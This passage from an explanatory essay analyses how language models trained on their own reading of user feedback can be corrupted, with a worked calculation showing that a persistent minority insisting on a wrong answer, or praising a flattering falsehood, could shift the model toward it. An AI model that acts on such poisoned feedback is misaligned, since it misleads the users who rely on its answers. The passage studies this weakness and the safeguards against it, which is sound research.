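Everything so far assumes that the feedback is true. The hint experiment of Shen and colleagues also suggests what happens when it isn't, since three of the four hints for every question named a wrong answer. For a typical question, even with the least influential hint, Qwen3-8B assigned the hinted letter a probability of 0.986 and Olmo3-7B assigned it 0.862. The models had to answer immediately, and might have resisted more false hints if they had reasoned first. But a self-teacher also scores a finished answer without writing any new reasoning.

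Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.90 and a wrong letter 0.05. A user insists that the wrong letter is correct, and the self-teacher's probabilities become 0.005 for the correct letter and 0.985 for the wrong one. The correct letter then gets a score of −5.2 and the wrong one 3.0. The user's confident mistake produces a strong training signal, and the formula is the same whether the mistake is honest or deliberate.

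Other users don't necessarily correct the damage. If all other messages are unrelated to the answer and the self-teacher's weights are frozen, the policy with the lowest average KL loss averages the self-teacher's log-probabilities under the two kinds of message, weighted by how often each occurs, and rescales the result. With the probabilities above, the wrong letter becomes more likely than the correct one once about 35 per cent of messages insist on it. If the self-teacher's weights follow the policy's, unrelated messages eventually have no effect, because the self-teacher makes the same predictions as the policy. A small but persistent minority could then make the wrong letter more likely than the correct one. This is a calculation under simple assumptions, not an observed attack, but it shows why having many satisfied users gives little protection if their messages don't address the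 answer.

Praise is also unreliable. If users praise a flattering but false answer, the evidence reading makes that answer more likely, as hindsight relabelling does. Under the instruction reading, praise contains no request for a change, so the score may be close to zero, leaving the falsehood uncorrected.

A reliable checker would help limit the effect of misleading feedback. In the update that Cai and colleagues use for successes, the checker determines whether a token's probability rises or falls, so a false complaint about a correct program could weaken the program's reward but not turn it into a penalty. VPD's teacher step could likewise train the model to disregard complaints about correct answers, though Li and colleagues leave the effects of noisy feedback to future work. Both safeguards are hard to apply to advice, opinions or matters of taste, where no program can check the answer.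 VPD's labels would not protect against a misleading complaint if the same user supplied both.
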